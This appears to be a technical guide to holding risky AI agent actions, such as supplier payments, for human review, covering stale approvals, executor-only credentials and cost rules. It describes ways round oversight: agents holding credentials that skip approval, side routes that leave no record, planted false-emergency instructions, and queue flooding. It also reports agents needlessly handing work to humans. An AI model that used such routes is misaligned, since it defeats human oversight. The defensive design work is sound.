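Banks and their business customers have long had one person enter a large payment and another release it, and the software doesn't let the same person do both. This *separation of duties* means a single mistake, stolen login or dishonest employee isn't enough to move the money.

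An agent can remove the protection of two-person review without anyone noticing. Suppose a clerk used to enter payments and a manager released them. If an agent takes over the clerk's work, the payment still has two steps, but only one person looks at it. For payments in the top risk tier, the company needs two human reviewers, neither of whom gave the agent the task. If the first reviewer changes the amount or the account, the second has to approve the changed version, because the first is now its author.

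A second reviewer helps less than if the two made mistakes independently. In that case, if each wrongly approved 24 percent of unsafe actions, both would approve about 6 percent. But they read the same record and may believe the same false sentence, and each may relax because the other is also checking. The company can make their mistakes less likely to coincide by giving them different jobs. The first could phone the supplier, and the second could compare the account with the signed contract before seeing the first reviewer's decision.

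Second approvals also take up reviewers' time. If 10 of the 40 actions an hour need another three-minute review, the work rises from 120 to 150 minutes an hour, and three reviewers go from 67 to 83 percent busy. The second review also can't start until the first ends, unless the reviews run in parallel.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article doesn't require human approval of every action. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts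 on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

These duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would not normally count as one. The duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

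The word "effectively" matters most for a company that will have to comply. *SARC* takes it to mean that reviewers are available when an action reaches them, which a company can check from its waiting times. That is a reasonable minimum, but the testers in Anthropic's study were available for every prompt and still approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands. Results from test records would be better evidence of effective oversight because they show whether reviewers stop bad actions.

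## Carrying out an action after approval

Suppose the reviewer phones the supplier on Wednesday morning, hears that the new account is genuine, and approves the $4,200 payment. At noon the supplier asks one of the reviewer's colleagues about the money, and the colleague pays the invoice by hand in the bank's portal. At 16:00, when the executor sends approved payments to the bank, it sends this one too, and the company has paid $8,400. The idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because the colleague's payment didn't include it.

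In a worse version, the supplier phones back at noon to say the morning's confirmation was a mistake and the new account isn't theirs. The accounts department restores the old number in the supplier's entry. The approved tool call still contains the new number, so the money goes to the thief at 16:00.

The reviewer's decision was reasonable in both cases. The harm comes from a *stale approval*, where circumstances changed between approval and execution. Resuming the exact saved call, as *Agent-First Tool API* does, doesn't prevent this harm, because the call still contains an account number that the company has since corrected.

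*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an insurance example. An agent may approve claims below $5,000 by itself, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior approval. The paper therefore separates an *approval*, which is a recorded decision, from an *allowance*, which is permission to act now. A relevant change cancels the allowance, but the approval stays on record.

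In 42 scripted cases, 15 approvals became invalid after being granted. Bhadane and colleagues' controller held 14 of the affected actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. They compared it with a system that never rechecks approvals, which was bound to miss all 15. The test therefore shows that the rule works as intended, but not how often approvals become invalid in practice.

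### Checking the action again

The simplest remedy is to put the approved action through the gate a second time. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate that computes

d = Eval(A, P, S)

where A is the action in a standard form, P is the current set of rules, S is the recorded state of the relevant systems, and d is permit, defer or deny. The $4,200 payment first gets "defer". The reviewer's approval doesn't release it. The approval becomes part of S, and the gate evaluates the payment again. If S now also shows that the invoice is paid, and a rule forbids paying twice, the gate denies the payment.

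This works only if S is current. Fatmi recommends that the evaluation make no network calls, so another program has to fetch the invoice's status and the supplier's account number first. If the colleague paid the invoice in the bank's portal but hasn't updated the ledger, that program has to get the status from the bank.

When the gate permits an action, it issues a signed permission valid only for that action. The permission can have a time limit and allow only a single use, and an operator can revoke it before the executor uses it. In tests on one workstation, the median decision took 2.2 milliseconds. The executor refused all 50,000 attempts to act under outdated rules, and a million duplicate requests never caused an action to run twice. However, by the paper's formula, about 0.07 percent of attempts in normal operation ran without a valid permission, which fits poorly with these results.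 Fatmi attributes this to faults and malformed requests that the test program deliberately introduced.

*Right to History* also sends an approved action back through its whole pipeline, which checks whether the agent is still active and still has permission. The rule that held the action would normally hold it again, so the system adds a marker that switches off all the hold rules for this pass. If another rule now requires a review of this supplier for a different reason, the second pass skips that rule too. A safer marker would switch off only the rule that the reviewer has dealt with.

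The repeated checks in *Right to History* cover permissions but not whether the invoice is still unpaid, so they wouldn't stop the duplicate payment. The system also only records actions. An agent runs a command itself and then submits the result, so a payment would need a separate executor that waits for the second round of checks. The published tests cover holding and rejecting actions, but they don't change an agent's permissions while an action is held.

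*Guarded Commits* concentrates on proving what the reviewer approved. Just before execution, the executor checks four conditions:

- The path that the workflow actually took includes the required approval.
- The reviewer decided under the policy version, and with the record of earlier decisions, that the system fixed at the start.
- The action matches the hash of the version that the reviewer approved or edited.
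- If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, that decision or rule is valid for this case.

If a condition fails, the executor blocks the action, and the system checks the plan again or asks for a new review. This prevents anyone from swapping the account number after approval. However, none of the four conditions covers a payment a colleague has made by hand, so the company would have to add that check.

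Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the algorithm that checks whether a plan includes the required approvals. They generated 999 artificial plans, some of which lacked an approval, had the wrong kind, or had approvals on only some of the possible routes. The algorithm correctly accepted or rejected every plan, but the test did not involve a working approval system.

*Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) describes a system that compares what the agent relied on with what is true now. Each proposal lists the facts, rules, models and tools it depends on, with their versions. If any of these has changed, the system rejects the proposal as stale, and the agent starts again from current information. Unrelated changes don't cause a rejection.

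In the invoice case, the agent would read the ledger again, find the invoice paid and propose nothing. If the company had instead restored the supplier's old account number, the agent would propose a payment to that account. The reviewer's earlier approval wouldn't cover this new action, and the gate would send it to the queue because the supplier's account had just changed again.

Salas tried this on a fictional process for accepting new suppliers, in three runs. When the tax standard changed, the system repeated the tax check and kept the finished legal check. In a separate test, the operator withdrew a model that eight tasks depended on. The system rejected the old work and completed each task once with a substitute, while eight unaffected tasks kept the original model. That test ran on one computer with recorded model outputs, so it provides little evidence about speed or reliability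 in a large company.

Even if the last check runs one second before execution, a colleague could make the payment manually in that second. Bhadane and colleagues require that no relevant change can occur between the last check and the call. A company can enforce this only for changes that go through its own system, which is a good reason to route manual payments through the queue too.

### Credentials held only by the executor

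None of these checks helps if the agent can make the payment itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that before agents, the person who approved a change to a program typically also held the login needed to release it. Now the agent's process may hold the login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the change can go ahead without that person's approval.

In one design, only the executor holds the credential, and it acts only on a valid approval record. An attacker who controls the agent can prevent payments but can't forge an approval. Coding agents often don't keep credentials from the agent in this way. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials.

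Salas tested what happens when there is a second route to the outside system. When the executor was the only route, 18 authorised commands produced 18 outside effects. When a direct credential was also in use, there were eight more effects, none of which appeared in the central system's own records. Comparing those records with the outside system's log revealed all eight within about 130 milliseconds, but they had already happened. An accounts department can likewise check its records against its bank statement to find payments that bypassed the queue, but the check won't recover the money.

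### Checking what the action did

An approved call can also do more than the reviewer approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an application approves marking an invoice as paid. The database makes the change, but one of its automatic rules also creates a notification that nobody approved, and the call still reports success.

To catch such effects, the approval has to list the changes that the action may make. Let A be the approved changes and E the changes that the execution actually produced. The outcome is

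- *exact* if the system has seen all the changes and E = A;
- *diverged* if the system has seen all the changes and E ≠ A;
- *indeterminate* if the system can't establish that it has seen them all.

Later steps run only after an exact outcome. Zhang and colleagues call this arrangement the *Effect Commit Contract* and enforce it with a program called EffectMatch.

The approval is valid for one execution and for the current state of the task. If the company blocks the supplier after approving a payment, the approval no longer works. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before it sends anything, so a crash can't make it usable again. If the bank's reply is lost, sending the payment again requires a new approval. This rule is stricter than retrying with the same idempotency key and takes more of the reviewer's time, but it also protects the company when the bank doesn't support such keys.

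How much harm this check prevents depends on the target system. A database can hold its changes open while EffectMatch inspects them, and cancel them if they are wrong. For a bank transfer, which allows no such inspection, the program can restrict what the request contains, read back the result, and stop later steps if the result is wrong or unclear.

In 12 simulated business tasks, Zhang and colleagues omitted, duplicated, altered and added changes. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones. A conventional control, which cancels work only when a tool reports an error, saved all 117 wrong results. In a separate test, removing the single-use rule led to a duplicate effect in all 20 replays.

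The researchers wrote the list of approved changes themselves, using the request and the state of the data before execution. A company would have to do this for each kind of action. It couldn't have the agent do it, because a list based on the agent's own call would repeat any mistakes in that call.

The same study shows a limit of any review before execution. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 38 pairs of actions that looked identical beforehand, although one action in each pair had a hidden effect. The model allowed both actions in 8 pairs and blocked both in the other 30, so it let through 8 hidden effects and blocked 30 harmless actions. A more careful reviewer, human or model, couldn't have told the paired actions apart, because they differed only when executed.

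The designs compare as follows for the payment that a colleague has already made by hand:

| Source | What the approval is tied to | What happens on a mismatch | Would it stop the duplicate payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatmi | The exact action, the rules and the recorded state | Denies the action or defers it again | Yes, if the state includes the payment and a rule forbids paying twice |
| *Right to History* | The held action | Rejects it if the agent's permissions have changed | No |
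| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The action, the evidence, the policy version and the path | Blocks it and returns it for checking or review | No, unless the company adds a check |
| Salas | The facts, rules, models and tools listed in the proposal | Rejects it and has the agent start again | Yes, if the list includes the invoice's status |
| Zhang and colleagues | The expected changes, the task's state and one execution | Rejects it, or stops later steps if the effect has occurred | Yes, if the task's state includes the payment |

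### How exact an approval should be

If an approval depends on too many details, almost any change voids it. For example, if approval of a payment depends on everything in the supplier's entry, a new phone number would send the payment back to the reviewer, who has to study the same invoice again. These repeat reviews fill the queue, and hurried reviewers catch fewer bad actions.

The approval should therefore depend only on facts that could change the decision. For this payment, those are the amount, the account number, the invoice's status, the supplier's standing and the rule that sent the payment to the queue. Leaving one out is dangerous. If the invoice's status is missing, for example, the approval stays valid even after someone pays the invoice by hand, and the agent could pay it again.

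In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, an approval stays void even if the changed fact returns to its earlier value. If a supplier's account number changes twice in a day, for example, someone should find out why before anyone sends money to it.

A system can also avoid needless refusals by comparing an action's result, instead of its steps, with what was approved. Zhang and colleagues made the agent repeat a call in 36 runs, of which 27 still ended in the approved state and 9 ended in a wrong result. EffectMatch, which compares results, saved the 27 correct results and rejected the 9 wrong ones. The conventional control blocked 12 of the correct results and saved all 9 wrong ones.

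The comparison still has to include the right details, which for payments include the amount and the account. In a coarser setting, EffectMatch compares only the kind of change, the database table and the number of changes, so one payment to a thief would match one payment to the supplier.

An approval that is too loose covers cases that nobody has reviewed. Bindschaedler and colleagues used public records of human decisions to estimate how often a system could reuse an earlier decision instead of asking again:

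- For changes to software, exact matching would have avoided only 0.9 percent of reviews.
- For writing suggestions, it would have avoided 72 percent, but about 38 percent of the reused decisions differed from what the writer actually decided.
- For translations, the researchers added a rule that skipped review of short, apparently low-risk passages. About 63 percent of the additional skipped decisions differed from the translator's.

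A difference isn't always an error, since a translator may polish a sentence that was already acceptable. But the writing example shows that even exact matching can be too loose. The system matched the preceding text, the prompt template and the policy version, but probably left out something else that mattered to the writer.

For high-harm actions, reusing old decisions saves too little to justify the risk. A reviewer can instead approve a limited range of actions, such as a payment of "up to $4,200, to this account, by Friday". If the price then drops slightly, the payment doesn't need another review and still stays within limits a person has considered.

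### When a person completes the action

The reviewer may prefer to pay the invoice by hand, for example because the bank's software interface is down. The record contains everything needed, but the reviewer has to reserve it before opening the bank's portal. In the status table described earlier, this means moving the record from "approved" to "sending", with the reviewer as executor, so that the program can't send the same payment. After paying, the reviewer enters the bank's reference number and marks the record as done, which releases the ledger update and the notice to the supplier.

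Paying by hand bypasses the automatic checks, so the person should look up the invoice's status first and copy the account number from the confirmed supplier entry instead of the agent's proposal. A payment that needs two reviewers still needs both when someone makes it in the portal.

A reviewer can also edit the action before releasing it, for example by restoring the old account number. The edited payment has to go through the gate again, because a reviewer can mistype $4,200 as $42,000. In *Guarded Commits*, any change made after the system has saved the approval invalidates the approval. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a policy gate outside the agent and sets a stricter rule. Under that rule, approval may release only the exact call the reviewer saw, so an edited call would need a new record.

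If the reviewer rejects the payment, the reason determines what the agent may do next:

| Reason | What the agent may do | When the refusal ends |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has already paid the invoice | Update the ledger from the bank's reference number | Never |
| Nobody has confirmed the new account | Nothing until a person confirms it | When the accounts department confirms an account |
| The amount is wrong | Propose a corrected payment, which the gate checks afresh | When a corrected invoice or order is on file |
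| The invoice is fraudulent | Nothing | Only if a named person reopens the case |

The reviewer can choose the reason from a list and add a sentence for the user. A free-text reason by itself is risky, because a model may take "the account is wrong" as a request to find another account.

A new run may read the same unpaid invoice the next morning and propose the payment again, so the closed record has to remain where the gate can find it. When the gate checks whether a payment is already in the queue, it should search closed records too. If it finds a refusal that still applies, it returns that decision to the agent. Steps that depended on the payment, such as the notice to the supplier, have to be closed along with it.

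Stopping a run is different from rejecting its actions. In Joshi's runtime, a stop withdraws all open approval requests and refuses any later answers to them, and the program tells the model that nobody rejected the action. A later run may therefore propose the same action, such as a payment, which would be wrong after a real rejection.

### When nobody answers

The record for the $4,200 payment expires on Friday at 17:00. If nobody has decided by then, the payment must not go out, because the company can still pay the invoice on Monday but may never recover money sent to a thief. If expiry counted as approval, the company would let the most unreviewed payments through when its reviewers were busiest, and an attacker could flood the queue and wait.

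Errico's specification forbids releasing an action after its time limit if the action was waiting for information. If it was waiting for a person's approval, the specification only recommends refusing it. An operator who queues high-harm actions should apply the ban in both cases.

Joshi's runtime never answers an approval request automatically while it is running, because a timeout would replace the person's decision. But if requests wait indefinitely, someone may approve an old one months later. The separate "expired" status in the queue record mostly solves this problem.

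Designs differ on what should happen after a timeout. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose whether to end the action or keep it on hold. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) re-evaluates an action that was waiting for a condition, which often pauses it or sends it to a person. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system that coordinates groups of agents, doesn't treat a missing answer as approval. It keeps the open question and its context, and can pass them to the next agent up the hierarchy.

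For the invoice, the system can mark the record as expired, alert the head of accounts, and keep the matched purchase order, the copy of the invoice and the unsent notice, which are all still useful. If the head of accounts wants to go ahead with the payment, the system creates a new record from this material and adds fresh copies of the supplier's entry and the ledger. The agent doesn't have to match the invoice again, and nobody can approve the payment on last week's evidence.

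A reviewer may also press "approve" at 17:01, after the request has expired. Under the rules in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, the expiry takes priority, and the system accepts only the first final decision. The paper's released code holds actions, but it doesn't yet save a timeout as a final decision or carry out approved calls.

When a request is rejected or expires, *Right to History* deducts 20 percent of the amount reserved for the action from the agent's budget. The deduction is meant to discourage agents from testing the limits with repeated requests. It seems misplaced for expired requests, because it penalizes the agent for a reviewer's absence.

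The approval needs a time limit separate from the deadline for deciding. If the reviewer approves the payment on Wednesday but the bank's interface is down until Monday, the executor shouldn't send it on Monday without another check. The reminder also has to come well before the deadline. The invoice is due on Friday, so a reminder on Thursday morning leaves time to phone the supplier and pay.

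## When queuing is the right fallback and when it is not

If the new account is genuine, holding the $4,200 payment delays the supplier's money and wastes a reviewer's time, even when every part of the queue works. Whether the hold is worthwhile depends on how likely the payment is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong payment would do, and how often the reviewer would notice.

### An expected-cost rule

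The rule below doesn't come from any of the cited papers. It applies ordinary expected-cost arithmetic to a single action, using five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *H* is the harm if a wrong action goes through.
- *m* is the chance that the reviewer approves a wrong action.
- *D* is the cost of delaying a right action.
- *c* is the cost of the review.

If the gate lets the action run, the expected cost is pH. If the gate queues it, the company pays c in every case. With probability 1 − p the action was right, and the delay costs D. With probability p it was wrong, and the reviewer misses it with probability m, so the harm happens anyway. The expected cost of queuing is therefore c + (1 − p)D + pmH, which is less than pH when

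p(1 − m)H > (1 − p)D + c

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is what the review and the delay cost.

Suppose that 2 percent of such actions are wrong, a delay costs $100 and a review costs $5. The expected cost of queuing an action is then $98 for delaying correct actions plus $5 for the review, or $103. If a wrong action does $20,000 of harm, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of bad actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, prevents $54 of expected harm, so the queue costs more than it saves. A reviewer who catches 89 percent, the rate of Anthropic's classifier, prevents $356, well above the cost. The queue breaks even at a catch rate of about 26 percent.

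Changing one input at a time shows what matters most:

| Case | Harm prevented at a 13.6% catch rate | Harm prevented at an 89% catch rate | Cost of queuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $54 | $356 | $103 |
| The delay costs nothing | $54 | $356 | $5 |
| 20% of the queued actions are wrong | $544 | $3,560 | $85 |
| The harm is only $4,200 | $11 | $75 | $103 |

If the invoice isn't due until Friday and the reviewer decides on Wednesday, the delay costs almost nothing, and the queue is worthwhile even with a poor reviewer. A more selective gate also helps. If it queues only suspicious actions, so that one in five is wrong instead of one in fifty, the poor reviewer prevents losses worth more than six times the queue's cost.

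The last row shows that a routine $4,200 payment isn't worth queuing at these rates with either reviewer. A recent change of account makes the payment more likely to be wrong. Queuing becomes worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds about 3 percent with the better reviewer, or about 16 percent with the worse one.

### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also reject some legitimate actions. If they do so at a rate r, and each wrong rejection costs L, the right side grows by (1 − p)rL. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' test, volunteers caught 76 percent of unsafe actions but rejected 14 percent of legitimate ones. In the $20,000 case, such reviewers prevent $303 of harm. The queue is still worthwhile if a wrong rejection costs $500, because the queue then costs about $173, but at $2,000 per wrong rejection it costs about $381, which is more than the harm it prevents.

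Waiting can also bring new evidence. While a payment to a supplier's new bank account is queued, the supplier might call to say it never changed its account, which would expose the fraud even if the reviewer had not spotted it. But waiting can make a correct action wrong. If a colleague pays the invoice by hand in the meantime, approving the queued payment would pay it twice.

The harm from delay also depends on how busy reviewers are. When they are nearly at capacity, a record that barely justifies its own review may delay other records enough to outweigh the benefit of reviewing it.

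The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows p well for rare events. In the $20,000 case with the better reviewer, queuing prevents $89 of harm if p is 0.5 percent and $890 if p is 5 percent, and costs roughly $100 either way. A company should therefore try the rule at both ends of p's plausible range. If the answer changes, the company should decide based on the size of the worst loss. A one-in-fifty chance of losing $20,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $400. Treating the two as equal is reasonable for a company that makes thousands of such payments, but not for one that a single loss would put out of business.

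Another weakness of the rule is that it permits any H if p is small enough. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) objects to authorising actions this way and proposes a *Runtime Assurance Contract*, a set of mandatory conditions for a task, such as current data and an available reviewer. If any condition fails, or nobody knows whether it holds, the action can't run, even if everything else looks good.

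Zabolotnii compared the contract with a weighted risk score on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. With the example weights, the score let through 56 of the 63 cases that the gate should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. When tuned in hindsight, the score did as well as the contract. But under the paper's assumptions, the two agree in every case only if any single warning is enough to stop the action, and a score that strict no longer lets one factor offset another.

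The contract did much worse on 124 new cases written by another vendor's model, which had not seen the checks. It let through 35 of the 79 injected faults, as did the tuned score. Neither method can respond to a fault that no check detects.

The expected-cost rule can help a company set the limits of its risk tiers and decide how to handle actions in the middle tier. The company shouldn't use the rule to release an action from the top tier, where a mistaken estimate of p would do the most damage.

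### Why incident counts flatter the queue

A company that counts only incidents will see every extra queued action as an improvement. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, shows why this is misleading. Suppose a system has deteriorated and now fails on a share p₁ of its tasks. A fallback, such as human handling, fails on a smaller share p_f but costs f per task, measured in units of one failure. Moving T tasks to the fallback prevents (p₁ − p_f)T failures and adds fT in costs. Carrying on with the system is therefore cheaper overall when

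f > p₁ − p_f

If a measure rises with failures but leaves out how often the fallback is used, carrying on never scores better than withdrawal, whatever the value of f. The expected-cost rule applies the same comparison to a single action, where the failure rate is p without the queue and pm with it, and the cost of the fallback is (1 − p)D + c.

deVadoss illustrated the result with 2,000 simulated streams of 2,000 tasks each. Halfway through, the system's failure rate rose from 2 to 20 percent, while the fallback failed on 1 percent of tasks. A monitor that withdrew the system after an alarm cut the average number of failures from 219.9 to 40.6. When the fallback cost 0.15 of a failure per task, the total loss fell from 219.9 to 182.2. When it cost 0.20, the total loss rose to 229.4, although the number of failures was the same as before.

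When a smaller fault raised the failure rate only to 8 percent, withdrawal became the worse choice once using the fallback was about 0.07 times as bad as a failure. The simulations add little to the algebra, which deVadoss calls elementary, and they assume that every failure does the same harm and that f is known.

The first threshold is 19% of the cost of a failure. The fallback can therefore cost up to $3,800 per task before withdrawal costs more than it saves if a failure costs $20,000, but only $38 if a failure costs $200. Incident counts are therefore most misleading for minor actions, and a company that relies on them will tend to queue far too many of these actions. To correct this, it can report the number of held actions, the hours they waited and the resulting late fees alongside its incidents. deVadoss similarly wants regulators to require incident records to include the volume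 of fallback.

### Emergencies and actions that prevent damage

The no-effect argument helps only if leaving things as they are is safe, and in an emergency it isn't.

Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, studied 120 simulated runs of healthcare tasks in which problems accumulated over three stages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote plans for responding to the problems but didn't carry them out. In one run, a patient with a badly cut hand is registering at an emergency department when the registration system starts to fail. By the last stage, the patient has waited 20 minutes, the hand is going numb, and staff can't register anyone manually. GPT-5.5 planned to call clinical staff for an immediate assessment, keep the details already collected, and stop trying to register the patient.

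That plan separates the registration, which can sit in a local store for an hour without harming anyone, from the request for a nurse, which can't. If a gate treated both as messages to other systems and queued them together, it would dangerously delay the request for a nurse.

Some emergency actions therefore need permission in advance. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) describe *AuthGuard-R*, a gate for robots that shows how to grant this permission precisely. Before the robot starts, an operator signs a mission that lists the allowed actions, objects, areas, numerical limits and expiry time, along with conditions that must hold when the robot acts. The language model can propose anything, but the gate accepts only actions within the signed mission. A company could use the same kind of signed list to permit a few emergency actions without review.

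The list has to be narrow because attackers can fake emergencies. Chepuri and Srivastava's planned attacks include a false emergency message that tells the robot to stop, wait or return to base. A harmless-looking stop can be the attacker's goal, since repeated false warnings can keep a robot from doing its job. In their design, the robot can use text from its camera when planning, but that text can't change its mission.

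For an accounts agent, a sensible emergency permission would meet these conditions:

- It names an exact action with limits, such as pausing all outgoing payments for at most one hour.
- The trigger comes from a source that the model can't write to, such as a fraud alert on the bank's own authenticated channel.
- A person can reverse the action quickly and at little cost.
- The system alerts a named person at once, and the agent can't renew the permission.

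Chepuri and Srivastava's early results support the gate but not emergency permissions specifically. In 240 attack trials with two models, the models followed a planted instruction 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. As they point out, a gate that rejected everything would be secure but useless, yet it would have done equally well in these trials.

Other actions are urgent because they stop a loss already under way. Suppose an agent that monitors company cards sees a thief spending about $1,000 an hour and proposes to freeze the card. If review takes two hours, the delay costs $2,000. Using the earlier figures, with a 2 percent chance that the freeze is wrong and $20,000 of harm if it is, queuing costs $1,965 on average, and even a perfect reviewer prevents only $400 of expected harm. The agent should freeze the card immediately. A freeze is also easy to lift, so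 a mistaken one probably does far less than $20,000 of harm. Closing the account permanently can wait for a person, because the thief gains nothing from the delay once the card is frozen.

### Deadlines

An otherwise safe wait can become harmful when an action has a deadline. Zabolotnii gives the example of an agent that prepares a medication order. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the agent has to refresh it and try again. A qualified clinician must then review the order, within stated limits on queue length and response time. The agent can't place the order by itself, even if every tool call is technically permitted.

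The contract also has to name who is accountable, who owns the safe fallback, and when the decision is due. If the review doesn't arrive in time, the system holds the action in a safe state or stops, and it never treats silence as approval. This protects the patient from a wrong dose but leaves them untreated unless someone acts, so the owner of the fallback needs a specific task, such as phoning the doctor on duty before the dose is due.

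In an example from *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), a hospital's assistant drafts a reply about whether a patient should keep taking a drug after a possible side effect. The hospital has checked little advice of this kind, so the system holds the reply for verification. Holding the advice makes sense, but the patient may have another dose due that evening. It would be better to hold only the advice and send a fixed message that clinicians have approved in advance, saying that a clinician will reply and giving a number to call if the symptoms get worse.

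Before queuing an action with a deadline, the gate should compare the time left with the current wait for review. If review takes about two hours and the payment is due in one, the system can move the record up the queue or send it to someone on call. If neither is possible, it should refuse the action and tell the user immediately, so that they have time to make the payment by hand before the deadline.

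### Operations stopped half-way

Holding an action is most disruptive when the agent has already started a larger change. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's order database to a new server in four steps:

1. Stop taking new orders.
2. Copy the database.
3. Connect the shop to the new server.
4. Delete the old copy.

If the gate queues the third step, the shop takes no orders until someone answers. Queuing before the first step would keep the shop open during the wait, so the first three steps should go to the reviewer as one plan. The deletion should have its own record, because it is the only irreversible step and keeping the old copy during the wait does no harm.

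A gate that checks each call separately may allow an agent to pause orders, the first step in a sequence, because pausing is reversible. To prevent this, the tool's designers have to mark which steps leave the system in a state it can't stay in for long. The gate can then block such a step until a reviewer has approved the rest of the sequence.

Approval of the whole plan can become outdated like any other approval, so the executor still has to check conditions before each step. It also needs a prepared rollback, which here means reconnecting the shop to the old server. The reviewer has to approve the rollback together with the plan, because otherwise the gate might queue the rollback too and leave the shop closed.

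### Agents that hand over too much

The opposite mistake is to involve a person when the agent should have done the work. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) converted procedure manuals into 285 tasks with exact checks on which tools an agent must call and which it must not. Six models, mostly small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, attempted each task five times.

In the three customer-service areas (an airline, a shop and a telephone company), the most common forbidden call was a transfer to a human. It accounted for 224 failed checks, in cases where the policy expected the agent to handle the request. These areas had 132 tasks, or 3,960 attempts across the models, so agents made this error in less than 6 percent of attempts. The share is probably higher among the tasks that prohibited a transfer. Agents sometimes hand over requests needlessly, but this count doesn't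 measure how often they would misuse a queue, because a transfer hands over a whole conversation and a queue record holds only one action.

Skipped steps were a much larger problem. About three quarters of the 10,895 failed checks involved a required call that the agent never made, most often a lookup. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item in an order. The strongest model on the shop tasks, Qwen3.6 36B, made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and left it alone in all five attempts. Two smaller models checked only the order and then tried to change it.

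Someone reviewing that change would have had to make the same lookups. An agent should finish the lookups that policy requires before the gate creates a record, because many doubtful actions will then be clearly right or clearly impossible. Suspected fraud shouldn't have to wait for every lookup, but an agent shouldn't interrupt a person just because an order status is missing.

### Whether a queued action counts as progress

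Bai and colleagues count a fallback as recovery only if the agent takes a step that still advances its main task, such as a retry or a simpler procedure. They don't count handing over, or plans that only call for help, wait, keep a log or save raw data. As problems accumulated, the number of plans with a qualifying fallback fell from 104 of 120 to 31. The number in which the agent couldn't complete the core task without a person rose from 0 to 54 and then to 88.

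By this standard, an agent that queues the $4,200 payment hasn't recovered, because the supplier still hasn't been paid. The standard is useful for challenging reports that count queued actions as "handled".

But the gate stopped the high-harm action on purpose. The agent could advance the payment only by making it, so a score that rewarded doing so would reward bypassing the gate. Bai and colleagues say that their codes record what an agent did, not whether it was appropriate.

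This count also leaves out the value of the work the agent has saved. If a person needs 20 minutes to make the payment from scratch, but 3 minutes with a record that contains the matched order, the evidence and the exact call, the agent's preparation saves more than 11 hours over 40 records. Bai and colleagues' examples partly support this view. In one, an agent takes a patient's name by voice and stores the registration data locally, which counts as a fallback because registration continues. The best measure for a queue is how much work remains for the person, which a company can find by timing people with and without the records.

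### Someone who can finish the task

Saved work has value only if somebody can use it. In Bai and colleagues' last stage, all 120 plans asked for human help, but only 62 named both a role and a concrete task for it. The other 58 could have produced an alert that nobody acted on, even though everyone saw it. Bai and colleagues suggest that a good handover needs a specific recipient, a request, the evidence, a statement of what the agent will keep doing, and an acknowledgement that the recipient has taken over.

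A queue record can supply most of this, but storing it doesn't mean anyone has acknowledged it. The system should therefore treat a record as unclaimed until a person accepts it, and pass it to someone else if nobody does within a set time.

The reviewer also needs the authority to decide, the knowledge to judge the action, access to whatever is needed to complete it, and enough time. Zabolotnii doesn't count an assigned role as human oversight if the person in it can't respond in time. The system checks the reviewer's capacity when it requests the review, so an approval remains valid if the reviewer later goes home.

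In a small firm, the owner may be the only person who can approve payments. If the owner is on a plane until Saturday, a queued payment for an invoice due on Friday will be late, whereas an immediate refusal would let the firm ask the supplier for more time. A slower problem develops when an agent has done a job for years and the staff who knew how to do it have left. The company then has reviewers who can approve the work but nobody who can do it by hand, so it should keep a few people in practice if it wants to rely on the queue.

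### Conditions for queuing an action

An action belongs in the queue if all of these conditions hold:

| Condition | Why it matters | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The action isn't forbidden | A tired or deceived reviewer could approve it | Deny it |
| The proposed call is complete and exact | A reviewer can't approve an amount or a target that isn't there | Have the agent ask the user |
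| The agent has made the required lookups | Many doubts disappear without a person | Have the agent look up the facts first |
| A mistake would be severe and hard to reverse | Otherwise the delay and the review may cost more than the mistakes | Run the action, log it and keep an undo ready |
| The present state is safe to leave alone | Waiting prolongs any harm that the action would stop | Take a limited, reversible step that people authorised in advance |
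| A decision can arrive before the deadline | A late approval may be worth no more than a refusal | Send it to someone on call, or refuse at once and tell the user |
| No half-finished operation depends on it | The wait could leave a service offline | Get approval for the whole sequence before it starts, with a way back |
| A named person has the authority, knowledge, access and time to finish it | Otherwise the record will expire unread | Refuse the action and return the saved work to the user |
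| Reviewers catch enough bad actions to justify the cost | A queue that people approve without looking adds delay and little protection | Queue fewer and more suspicious actions, improve the evidence, or take the task away from the agent |
| The agent has no other route to the same effect | It could carry out the action while the record waits | Remove the credential or close the route before relying on the queue |
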